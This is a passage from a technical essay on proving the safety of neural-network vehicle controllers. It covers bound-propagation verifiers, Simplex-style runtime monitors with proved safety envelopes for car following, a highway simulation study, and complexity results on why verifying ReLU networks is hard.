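With α = 1, the upper bound is exactly 1 and the lower bound never falls below 0, so the method finds the true range without splitting anything. With α = 0, the upper bound would reach 2. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, automatically searches for good values of this slope, and the α in its name refers to that search.

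For a deeper network, the software works backwards from the output, replacing one layer of ReLUs at a time with lines until only the inputs remain. Over a given region of inputs, CROWN produces one linear function that is never above the network's output and another that is never below it (Everett, 2021, *Neural Network Verification in Control*). According to Li and colleagues, this takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic step in training a network.

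The bounds are usually looser than in this example. Suppose x can range from −1 to 2, so that either neuron may be on or off. The true range of y is still [0, 1], but even with the best slopes CROWN gives about [−0.33, 1.33]. This is too loose to prove the limit of 1.2 kN, so CROWN on its own would return "unknown".

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound first computes linear bounds for the whole region. If those bounds are inconclusive, it splits the region in two and computes new bounds for each part, which are tighter because the lines fit more closely over a smaller region.

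Halving the range from −1 to 2 gives two parts, −1 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 2. In the lower part, the second neuron is always off, and the linear bounds are [0, 0.5]. In the upper part, the first neuron is always on, and the linear bounds are [0.5, 1]. One split is therefore enough to prove the limit.

| Method | x from 0 to 2 | x from −1 to 2 | When the answer is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−1, 2] | [−1, 2] | The range is too wide |
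| Linear bounds, best slopes | [0, 1] | [−0.33, 1.33] | The bounds are too loose |
| Branch and bound | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | Time runs out |
| Case splitting with a solver | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | Time runs out |

α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound, but only after trying cheaper methods. Li and colleagues explain that it first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds once for the whole region. It starts splitting only if those bounds are inconclusive, and a graphics processor can then handle tens of thousands of parts at once. It can also split on whether a particular neuron is on or off, as Reluplex does, using a technique called β-CROWN.

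Each year researchers compare such tools in a competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. Marabou did not take part. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, got nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing would therefore raise a tool's expected score only if its chance of being right was greater than 15 in 16.

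A proof by any of these methods covers every input in the stated range, because each bound holds at every point of its region and the regions together cover the whole range. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate term, falsification, for methods that only search for counterexamples, because failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

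The proof depends on how the computer does its arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. The same input can then pass on one machine and fail on another if the output is extremely close to the limit. In the example, the true maximum is 1 kN and the limit is 1.2 kN, so rounding errors are far too small to matter. An engineer with a smaller margin could prove a slightly stricter limit than the vehicle needs.

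### From networks to control

Researchers developed many of these methods for image classifiers, but the later tools can handle much more than a network. Li and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as a tool for bounding any function built from supported operations, which include multiplication, division, square roots, sines, tangents and ReLU. An engineer can therefore combine the network with the equations of a car with air resistance, or with a steering model that uses trigonometry, and verify them as one function. The engineer can also include gusts and sensor errors as extra inputs with stated limits.

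The software can combine several requirements with "and" and "or". It can check a Lyapunov function, bound the vehicle's next state, or test a barrier function, which proves that the vehicle never leaves a safe region. The method is not limited to networks. The same software could check a PID controller on a nonlinear vehicle, because computing a PID controller's output from its three inputs takes only addition and multiplication.

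Li and colleagues also explain that the set of inputs must be a box, with a separate lower and upper limit for each quantity. The safe region of a vehicle is usually curved, so if the engineer demands that a Lyapunov function decrease throughout the surrounding box, the proof is likely to fail even when the controller is sound. The engineer can instead require that, at every point of the box, either the state lies outside the curved region or the function decreases.

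Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify. The linear bounds change smoothly enough with the network's weights that training can improve both the bounds and the controller's performance. Li and colleagues report that a controller trained this way for a simplified quadrotor was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. PID controllers for linear plants don't need this step, but the result shows that the difficulty of verifying a network depends partly on how it is trained.

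### What a proof about the network leaves out

The main objection to these methods is that a result about the network alone does not establish how the vehicle will behave, as the cruise-control example showed. The ACAS Xu proofs likewise establish what the network advises, but not that two aircraft will stay apart when one follows the advice, because that also depends on how quickly that aircraft turns and what the other one does.

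Everett explains that including the vehicle makes the problem harder because the network's output affects its next input, so any looseness in the bounds at one step enlarges the set of inputs at the next. Over many steps the bounds can become too wide to prove anything useful, even if each step adds only a little. A proof over a long drive therefore needs tight bounds on the reachable set, or a Lyapunov function, which avoids following the motion step by step.

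Supporters can answer that engineers have already produced such proofs for real machines. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* tested its network on a two-wheeled balancing robot after proving that the closed loop was stable near the upright position. The network ran in real time on the robot's own computer and was compared with a linear-quadratic regulator, a linear controller whose gains minimise a combined cost of error and effort. According to the paper, the network controlled the robot better because it approximately kept the robot within set limits on its motion. In one task, it issued a large corrective command to keep the position error within its limit. The comparison was not with PID, and the proof covers only a region around the upright position, as a proof for PID on the same robot probably would.

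## The case for a proved safety monitor around an unproved network

Some researchers leave the network unproved and prove a small rule about its commands instead. The rule only has to separate safe commands from possibly unsafe ones, which is much simpler than choosing a good command. For a car following another car, the rule needs two speeds and a distance, however large the network is, and it stays valid when engineers retrain the network.

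### Network, monitor and fallback

Engineers call such a rule a safety envelope. For each state of the vehicle, it gives the commands that provably keep the vehicle safe. A monitor checks each of the network's commands against the envelope, and a fallback controller takes over when a command fails the check. This arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The combined system keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another (Crenshaw, 2008). The fallback can be much less capable than the network, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex.

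The fallback can be a PID-style loop. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) balanced a rod on the end of a motor-driven arm using a 769-parameter network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Their fallback multiplies two angles and their rates of change by four fixed gains, so it amounts to the proportional and derivative terms of two PID loops. They estimated an ellipsoid of states from which this fallback recovers, using a quadratic function xᵀPx similar to the Lyapunov function for the cruise-control car. The fallback takes over when the function rises above 1, and the network resumes control once the value drops below 0.1. The gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching.

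Computing the function takes less than 0.4 microseconds. The monitor also switches to the fallback if the network's command arrives late, which could happen because the slowest response took 3.98 ms of a 4 ms control period. In one test, a push started to topple the rod while the network was in control, and the fallback recovered it.

This monitor checks only the present state, so one bad command could in principle push the rod past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting one step ahead. They left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region of recovery. The problem never arose in their experiments. An envelope for a car can include the prediction with almost no extra computing time.

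### Deriving an envelope for a following car

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a safety envelope for a car following another in a single lane. Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and the car ahead at 20 m/s. Both are 5 m long and can brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks a new command at least every 0.5 s. The gap is measured from the front of one car to the front of the other, so the cars collide if it falls below 5 m.

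In the worst case, the car ahead brakes as hard as it can and stops after 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. If the following car also brakes at once, it stops after 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 m, 50 m more. With the vehicle length added, the gap must exceed 55 m. Below that, no controller could guarantee safety, so the proof assumes that the following car starts with enough room to brake.

Any other command needs a larger gap, because 0.5 s may pass before the monitor can intervene again. At a constant 30 m/s, the car travels 15 m in that time and then needs 90 m to stop. If it accelerates at 5 m/s², it travels slightly more than 15 m, reaches 32.5 m/s and then needs 105.6 m to stop.

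| Command | Distance the own car covers before stopping | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 90 m | 55 m |
| Keep the present speed | 105 m | 70 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 121.25 m | 86.25 m |

The car may therefore keep its present speed only if the gap exceeds 70 m, which leaves 65 m of clear road. In general, a car with speed v may apply an acceleration a for up to T seconds if the gap d satisfies

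d > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + L

In this formula, w is the speed of the car ahead, B is the hardest it can brake, b is the minimum braking the car behind can rely on, and L is the vehicle length. The formula assumes that the car behind doesn't stop within the interval or brake harder than b. Prebet and colleagues give separate conditions for those cases. If the car behind could rely on only 3 m/s² while the car ahead could still brake at 5 m/s², keeping the present speed would require a gap of 130 m.

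The rule works for a trip of any length because every permitted command leaves the car able to brake in time at the next check. Suppose the gap is at the 70 m limit, the own car keeps its speed, and the car ahead brakes. After 0.5 s the own car has moved 15 m, while the car ahead has moved 9.4 m and slowed to 17.5 m/s. The gap is now 64.4 m, which is exactly the limit for braking at the new speeds. If the car ahead does anything else, the own car has more room. The same argument applies to every later interval.

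Prebet and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof holds for every choice of the constants, even if the car ahead changes its acceleration at any moment. They also proved the reverse case, in which the other car is behind and the fallback is to accelerate.

The derivation uses no property of the network, so the envelope covers a whole family of controllers, as the Routh–Hurwitz inequality does for PID gains. The envelope would be just as useful around a PID speed controller, since stability alone does not prevent a collision.

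### From a proof to a running monitor

An engineer can make mistakes when translating an envelope into software by hand. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) automates this step. It takes a model already proved safe and derives a formula relating the measurements before a decision to the values after it. If the formula holds for a decision, the model's controller could have made the same decision, so the safety proof covers it.

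ModelPlex can also derive a monitor that checks whether the vehicle's observed motion is possible under the model. If the brakes fade, for example, the car may slow less than the model allows. The proof then no longer applies, as Mitsch and Platzer note. The monitor starts the fallback, but this guarantees safety only if there is a known limit on how far the vehicle can depart from the model.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the result on robot hardware. The safety of their method depends on how accurately the model describes the physical surroundings, and the monitors check whether the two match while the machine runs.

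The simplest response to a rejected command is to use the fallback, which for the following car means braking. A shield, which is less drastic, uses the network's highest-ranked command that the envelope permits. Suppose the gap is 75 m and the network ranks accelerating first, keeping speed second and braking third. Both methods reject accelerating, which needs a gap of more than 86.25 m. The monitor then brakes, while the shield keeps the present speed, which is safe at gaps above 70 m.

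### The highway study

Prebet and colleagues tried both methods on a challenge problem from a 2025 conference, in which a network drives a car on a simulated highway. The network receives the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others. It scores three commands (brake, keep speed and accelerate), and the car follows the highest-scoring one. Their first network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. They trained it by reinforcement learning in highway-env, the simulator that the challenge supplied.

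In the simulator's ordinary traffic, this network had no crashes in 1,000 runs. Prebet and colleagues then made the car ahead brake hard and limited the own car to its guaranteed minimum braking. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run began with enough room to brake. With the monitor or the shield, it never crashed. The full results are in slides that accompany the paper; the reward is the simulator's score for good driving, which the training tries to maximise:

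| Controller | Reward, ordinary traffic | Crashes | Reward, hard braking ahead | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 17.63 | 0% | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| Network with monitor | 16.72 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |
| Network with shield | 17.63 | 0% | 16.47 | 0% |

The software in these runs was simpler than the theory requires. The monitor was a Python program without VeriPhy's guarantees about the code. The shield should also have checked that the traffic moved as the model predicts, but the simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore reduced the check to whether the car still had room to brake. The zero crash rates are good test results, but the proof covers only the model.

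They also searched the first network for every state in which its command violates the envelope, considering only the controlled car and one car ahead. The search took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 unsafe regions of the input space. Simulations from states in these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

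Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network on more dangerous situations. The car ahead had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each control step, and 80% of the training runs began in states from which braking could still prevent a crash. They reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier and assumed that the controlled car could always brake at 5 m/s². The second network had no crashes in 1,000 simulations in which the car ahead braked hard.

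Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions, this time in 1.9 hours and with two to five cars on the road. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car ahead braked hard. The 1,000 clean runs had therefore missed thousands of states in which the network drives into the car ahead. The number of regions is still a poor measure of risk, since a region can be tiny or contain only states the car almost never reaches.

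*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) had already reported the same pattern in a network that steers a simulated airship around obstacles. The airship flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but verification found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the network's input space. The danger came from particular sequences of gusts that random wind almost never produces.

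### Where the specification and the simulator disagreed

Prebet and colleagues attributed much of the networks' poor behaviour to differences between the challenge's written specification and its simulator. In the specification, the brake command always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, the command lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a proportional controller then moves the car's speed towards the target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore speeds up after a brake command, because its new target is 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues changed this setting before training their own networks.

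The first network still learned from traffic that was too gentle. The specification lets the car ahead brake at full force at any time, but the other cars in the simulator follow a model designed for studying congestion and rarely brake hard. The simulator also gives the controlled car its maximum braking, while the specification guarantees only a minimum. The default runs also seem to start from a small subset of the permitted states.

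The simulator moves the cars in short jumps instead of continuously, and this mismatch also caused false alarms. In 181 of the second network's crash cases in ordinary traffic and 40 of its crash cases with hard braking ahead, the controlled car crashed even when it braked, which the proof rules out. These crashes disappeared when Prebet and colleagues used smaller jumps, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network itself remained. They concluded that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe car controllers.

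### Using the envelope to verify the network

The search for unsafe regions used the envelope as a specification for the network, a method Teuber and colleagues call VerSAILLE. In every state where braking would still prevent a collision, the network must output a command that the envelope permits. At 30 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s, for example, it must brake at any gap between 55 m and 70 m and must not accelerate until the gap exceeds 86.25 m. A verifier checks all speeds and gaps for violations. If none exists, the network replaces the monitored controller in the proof, and the car can run without a monitor on a trip of any length.

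A theorem prover handles the car's motion and a network verifier handles only the network, as in the crosswind proof by Daggitt and colleagues. After retraining the network, engineers have to repeat only the network verification.

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the specification contains curves, but the standard verifiers that Teuber and colleagues built on accept only linear conditions. Their tool, NCubeV, encloses each curve between straight segments and passes the resulting linear problems to such a verifier. It then checks each apparent counterexample against the exact curves and keeps only the real ones. This check is manageable because NCubeV works on one linear piece of the network at a time. The tool can also list every unsafe region, which engineers can use to guide retraining.

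Teuber and colleagues tried this on networks for adaptive cruise control, and each analysis took 47 to 300 seconds. One network, with four layers of 64 neurons, chose unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the runs inside the unsafe regions. NCubeV then proved the retrained network safe for trips of any length, except at very small distances (below 0.08 in the model's units), for which they proposed an emergency-braking backup.

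That success came on an easier problem than real highway driving, because the car ahead kept a constant speed and the controlled car could brake at 100 units, about ten times the acceleration of gravity if the units are metres and seconds. A harder test used aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 270 ReLU neurons, the largest NCubeV had verified by then. NCubeV analysed one network for each of eight possible previous instructions to the pilot, with the other aircraft in level flight. It proved two networks safe and found thousands of unsafe regions in each of the other six, taking up to 5.5 hours per network.

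Both highway networks failed this kind of verification as well. After a failed verification, the engineer has to retrain the network, possibly several times, whereas the monitor made the first network usable in simulation without changing its weights. The monitor's check also takes the same few multiplications regardless of the network's size.

### The price of caution

An envelope has to allow for the worst case, so it rejects many commands that would have been harmless. If the car ahead were certain to stay at 20 m/s, the monitored car could safely hold 30 m/s until the gap shrank to 20 m. The envelope requires 70 m because the car ahead might brake at full force. The monitored car would therefore brake in many situations where most drivers would not, and on a busy road other cars could keep moving into the space it leaves.

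The highway study gives a rough measure of how much a monitor reduces performance. In ordinary traffic, the monitor lowered the reward by about 5%, while the shield did not lower it. Much of the monitor's caution thus came from braking when a milder command would have been safe. But a shield needs a network that ranks several commands, so it can't be used with one that outputs a single force or steering angle, like the speed controller in the running example. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another remedy, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary fallbacks.

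Monitors that calculate the vehicle's possible future motion as it drives can be even more cautious. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, used one on a small simulated robot that a network steered past obstacles absent from its training. Every 0.2 s, the monitor computed a reachable set for the next few steps and switched to the fallback if the set touched an obstacle. When they extended the prediction from 10 steps to 30, the fallback's share of the driving time rose from 27% to 32%, and the task took about 89 s instead of 78 s. Longer predictions detect obstacles earlier but have looser bounds, so some of the extra switching was unnecessary.

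Loosening a monitor to avoid false alarms also gives up some protection. Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that slows in stages as it approaches an obstacle, then stops. They kept its side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many false stops. The network's speed limit of 1 m/s kept the rover slow enough for the small zones to work. They set all the zones by experiment and had no proof that they were safe.

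### When no fallback is safe

The argument for a monitor depends on a safe command being available whenever the monitor intervenes. For a single car following another, braking always works as long as the monitor acts in time. A balancing robot cannot simply stop, and its fallback controller can recover only from a limited range of states. If a push carries the robot outside that range, switching to the fallback may not prevent a fall.

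Traffic can also leave the car with no safe option. The highway proof covers only one other car, either ahead or behind. With one car close in front and another close behind, the envelope for the front car may require braking while the one for the rear car requires acceleration, and the proof doesn't resolve this conflict. An engineer could assume that the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance, but the guarantee would then depend on that driver.

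Some studies assume that the fallback is safe without proving it. Yang and colleagues assumed that their fallback would always steer the robot safely around an obstacle and leave it where the network could resume. They acknowledge that the fallback could put the robot in states from which the network cannot recover. Two controllers that are each acceptable alone may behave badly when the system switches between them. A PID fallback needs particular care, because its integral term can build up a large value while the network is in control and then cause a jolt when the fallback takes over.

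Even a reliable fallback may prevent the vehicle from doing its job. For example, a car that stops behind an obstacle and never moves again satisfies its collision envelope but never reaches its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing safety filters for driving focus on local matters such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether the vehicle can still complete its route.

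Prebet and colleagues suggest verifying the network in advance when no fallback is obvious. Every state the proof covers still needs a safe command, but the network itself can supply it, so the engineer doesn't have to design a second controller.

### Dependence on the sensors

The monitor compares measured speeds and distances with the envelope, so a false reading can make it approve a dangerous command. If the speed sensor reads 29 m/s when the car is travelling at 30 m/s, the calculated minimum gap for keeping speed falls from 70 m to 63.6 m. If engineers know that the sensor is never off by more than 1 m/s, they can add 1 m/s to every reading before the check. This margin doesn't help if the sensors fail to detect the car ahead.

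Nesti and colleagues reduced this risk on their rover by giving the monitor only distances from a LiDAR (a laser range sensor) and leaving the camera images to the less trusted side of the system. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the architecture to perception rather than low-level control, and has the safe and learned parts cooperate there. A verified network or PID controller that follows another car needs the same protection, because it would act on the same false reading.

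## How much harder a three-layer network is to analyse, and why

To prove a neural network safe, an engineer must analyse what happens inside it, which an engineer who relies on a monitor can ignore. Schöning and Pfisterer's objection that a neural controller cannot be tested completely suggests that this analysis is hopeless, while supporters of direct verification consider it possible but computationally demanding. Both sides can cite theorems, and which side is right about a particular controller depends mostly on its number of inputs and hidden layers, and much less on its number of weights.

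### Cutting the input space with planes

A hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, and it is on when the total is positive. The speed controller has three inputs, so each combination of input values is a point in three-dimensional space. The points where a neuron's total is zero form a plane, with the neuron on at one side and off at the other. For the neuron from the earlier example, which adds force once the speed error exceeds 2 m/s, this is the plane where the error equals 2 m/s.

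In a region that no plane crosses, each neuron stays either on or off. The network's command there is the sum of the three inputs, each multiplied by a fixed gain, plus a constant, which is a PID law with an offset. A PID controller is linear, so it has one such formula for the whole space, while the network has a separate formula for each linear piece. The number of pieces is therefore a reasonable first measure of how much harder the network is to analyse.

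Sixty-four neurons have 2⁶⁴ combinations of on and off, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is too many to check one by one. Most of these combinations cannot occur, because 64 planes divide a three-dimensional space into far fewer regions.

The count is easiest to see with two inputs, where each neuron cuts a flat sheet along a line. The tenth line crosses the nine earlier lines in at most nine points. Those points divide it into at most ten stretches, and each stretch splits one existing region in two, so the tenth line adds at most ten regions. Sixty-four lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 64) = 2,081 regions. With three inputs, each new plane meets the earlier planes in lines, and the same argument gives a maximum of

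1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 = 43,745

The four terms are the numbers of ways to choose none, one, two or three of the 64 planes.

A real network may have fewer pieces, because some planes may lie outside the range of speeds and errors in which the car operates, and others may coincide. In the two-neuron network that copies a PID controller, both neurons switch along the same plane, and the formula is the same on both sides of it.

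A second hidden layer makes a much bigger difference. Within one piece of the first layer, everything that reaches the second layer is linear in the three inputs, so each second-layer neuron can cut that piece along another plane, generally a different one in each piece. Each of the 43,745 pieces can split into at most 43,745 smaller ones, which gives an upper bound of about 1.9 billion. The bound is crude because 64 planes seldom all cross one small region, let alone divide it into as many parts as possible. Still, the second layer multiplies the number of parameters by only 14 and the bound on the number of pieces by more than 43,000.

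### Checking every piece

The simplest complete verification method is to list all the pieces and check each one. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025, revised September 2026), Froese, Grillo and colleagues give an algorithm for this and prove how long it takes. They count layers of weights, so their "2-layer" network is the three-layer network of the running example.

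The algorithm first lists the regions that the first hidden layer's planes create. For each region, it stores the inequalities that mark the boundaries and the linear formula that holds inside. To get the formula, it sets the rows of weights for neurons that are off to zero, then multiplies by the next layer's weights. If there is a second hidden layer, it cuts each stored region again with that layer's planes and discards any combination of on and off neurons whose region has no volume.

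To check a limit on the command, the software then finds the largest value of each piece's linear formula subject to linear inequalities. Each of these problems is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The largest value over all the pieces is the network's exact maximum, so the check never returns "unknown". For the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the formulas in the three pieces are 0, x and 1, so the maximum is 1 kN.

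For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers of weights and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, the running time is about

n^((ℓ−1)d)

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of bits needed to write the problem down. With three inputs and one hidden layer, this is n³. Doubling the hidden layer to 128 neurons raises the maximum number of pieces from 43,745 to 349,633, about eight times as many. Extra inputs and extra layers cost more, because they raise the exponent.

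The following table gives the maximum number of pieces for hidden layers of 64 neurons. The times assume a computer checks 1,000 pieces a second, a round number chosen for illustration.

| Inputs | Pieces, one hidden layer | Time | Pieces, two hidden layers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 2 seconds | 4.3 million | 1.2 hours |
| 3 | 43,745 | 44 seconds | 1.9 billion | 22 days |
| 4 | 679,121 | 11 minutes | 4.6 × 10¹¹ | 15 years |
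| 5 | 8.3 million | 2.3 hours | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 2,200 years |
| 8 | 5.1 billion | 59 days | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 830 million years |

A network that replaces a PID controller needs the same three inputs, or perhaps one or two more, such as the slope of the road. With one hidden layer, enumerating the pieces is feasible for three to five inputs, and many processors can share the work because the pieces are independent. With two hidden layers, enumeration is still realistic for three inputs, but it is realistic for four or five only if the true number of pieces is far below the bound. Eight inputs, the number in Liu and Huang's drone controller, would strain the method even with one hidden layer of this size.

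Enumerating every piece is infeasible when the network's input comes from a camera. Even a tiny greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels supplies 4,096 inputs. When a network has at least as many inputs as hidden neurons, those neurons can be on or off in every possible combination, so one hidden layer of 64 neurons could have 2⁶⁴ pieces. Checking them all at 1,000 per second would take about 585 million years, and practical vision networks are far larger.

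These figures are for the simplest method, and a solver that splits cases only where necessary can do much better. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The crude bound for such a network is about 10³⁸ pieces, yet their solver, Reluplex, proved several properties. Verification can therefore succeed even when a large bound suggests that enumeration would fail.

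### Why no method is fast for every network

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some efficient algorithm can answer. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check efficiently. One question in NP is whether some input makes this network command more than 1.2 kN. If the answer is yes, such an input is the proof, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

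Verifying a network means determining the opposite, whether the command stays within the limit for every input. A "no" has a short proof, the same counterexample, but a "yes" may not. Questions of this kind form the class coNP. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for everything in NP, and coNP-hard if the same holds for coNP. An efficient algorithm for either kind of problem would mean that P equals NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, no algorithm can verify every network efficiently.

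Katz and colleagues had already proved verification hard for networks with any number of outputs, and other researchers had done so for networks with one output and any number of layers. Neither result covers a network as simple as the speed controller, which has one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard even for a network this simple. Their result holds for any set of inputs that contains an open region, however small, and they concluded that the difficulty is an "intrinsic property of the ReLU layer itself". An engineer therefore can't avoid the worst case by removing layers or by checking a smaller range of speeds.

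This hardness theorem describes how the analysis time grows over an infinite family of ever larger networks, with ever more inputs. It puts no lower limit on the time for one network with 321 parameters. It also concerns the hardest networks of each size, while an engineer has to verify only the one that training produced. So although it is the best theorem for arguing that the analysis is hopeless, it doesn't prove that.

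The same difficulty also arises outside neural networks. A zonotope is a shape, such as a box, formed by adding line segments together. Engineers use zonotopes to enclose the reachable sets of vehicles under all kinds of controllers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues show that checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is equivalent to verifying a one-hidden-layer network without biases, so someone analysing a PID loop with zonotopes can run into the same hard problem.

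### The effect of more inputs

For any fixed number of inputs and layers, enumeration takes polynomial time, such as n³, and is therefore efficient in the technical sense. But the exponent depends on the number of inputs. A better algorithm might remove that dependence and run in time F(d) · N^c, where d is the number of inputs, N is the size of the problem, c is a constant and F can be any function. Adding an input would then multiply the time by a possibly large factor that does not depend on the number of neurons. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable and form the class FPT.

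One of the questions about networks in this class is whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues gives an algorithm that decides this in time (d + 1)^d times a polynomial, where d is the number of inputs. The factor (d + 1)^d is 64 for three inputs and 7,776 for five, regardless of the number of neurons in the layer.

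Verification almost certainly has no fixed-parameter algorithm. In the later paper, Froese and colleagues prove that it is W[1]-hard, even with one hidden layer. (Strictly, their theorems concern the opposite question, whether the output is ever positive.) A fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would therefore give one for every problem in the class W[1], including the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a network of points contains k points that are all joined to one another. Researchers have looked for such an algorithm for decades without success.

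The proof encodes a clique problem in a neural network. In a small example, a graph has two red points, two green and two blue, with lines joining some of them. The problem is to decide whether the graph contains three points, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other. The red points are numbered 1 and 2, the green points 4 and 8, and the blue points 13 and 21. No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum.

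The neural network has one input per colour. Three hidden neurons can make a narrow spike, and the first input gets a spike of height 1 at each red number, which adds 1 to the output when that input equals 1 or 2. The other two inputs work the same way. For every line in the graph, three more neurons make a spike where the inputs for the two colours it joins add up to the sum of its two numbers. For example, a line from red 1 to green 8 gives a spike where the first two inputs add up to 9.

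The input (1, 8, 13) therefore scores 3 for choosing valid points and 1 more for each pair that is joined, which gives 6 if all three pairs are joined. If the graph has no trio of valid points with all three pairs joined, the network's output never exceeds 5 for any input, so proving a limit of 5 means proving that no such trio exists. With k colours the network needs only k inputs, and a perfect score is k + k(k − 1)/2.

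The problem is easy with three colours because a computer can try every trio, just as it can enumerate the pieces of a three-input controller. But with 20 colours and 50 points of each, there are about 10³⁴ combinations. The example also shows that hard networks can be contrived. A speed controller whose command jumped up and down at hundreds of exact combinations of inputs would be a bad one, and an engineer would probably retrain it before trying to verify it.

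Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a network's maximum output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, and that the problem is also hard when parameterized by the number of inputs. Unless P equals NP, fast methods such as CROWN must therefore give very loose bounds for some networks.

### The effect of depth

Each additional hidden layer moves verification up a level in a hierarchy of complexity classes, W[1], W[2] and so on. Each class contains the one before and is widely believed to be larger than it. The construction for deeper networks is simpler than the one with spikes, because several ReLU layers can simulate a chain of "and" and "or" conditions.

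Depth alone also makes verification hard. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with a single input, if the number of layers can grow. With one input, a hidden layer of 64 neurons cuts the line into at most 65 pieces. A second such layer can cut each piece into at most 65 more, which raises the bound to 4,225, and a third raises it to 274,625.

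Engineers who want a network that is easy to enumerate should therefore add neurons to the existing hidden layer before adding another layer. With three inputs, 128 neurons in one layer give at most 349,633 pieces. Splitting them into two layers of 64 raises the bound to 1.9 billion. A deeper network might control the vehicle better or need fewer neurons, but for a low-level controller it seems sensible to try the wide version first.

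### The network's greatest sensitivity

Engineers also want to know how strongly a controller can react to a small change in its inputs, such as an error in the speed reading. The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. For a proportional term with Kp = 500, this ratio is the same everywhere, so a reading that is off by 0.1 m/s changes the command by 50 N. If a network behaves like this term but adds another 300 N for each m/s of error above 2 m/s, its slope there is 800, and the same false reading changes the command by 80 N.

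In a ReLU network the slope is constant within each piece, so the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of any piece. Estimates that avoid checking every piece tend to be too high. In the earlier two-neuron network, each neuron alone can change the output by as much as the input changes, so adding the two effects gives a bound of 2. The three pieces have slopes 0, 1 and 0, so the true constant is 1.

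Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for Euclidean distance, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extend the result to other distance measures and show that the problem is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor is hard.

The constant is easier to find for an input-convex network, whose weights are restricted so that its output is a bowl-shaped function of its inputs. An efficient algorithm can find it if distance is measured as the sum of the changes in the separate inputs. This is of limited use for controllers, because a command that rises with the error and then levels off is not bowl-shaped. For the speed controller, enumeration is again enough, because the software has to compare the slopes of at most 43,745 pieces.

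### What the refuted hypothesis changes

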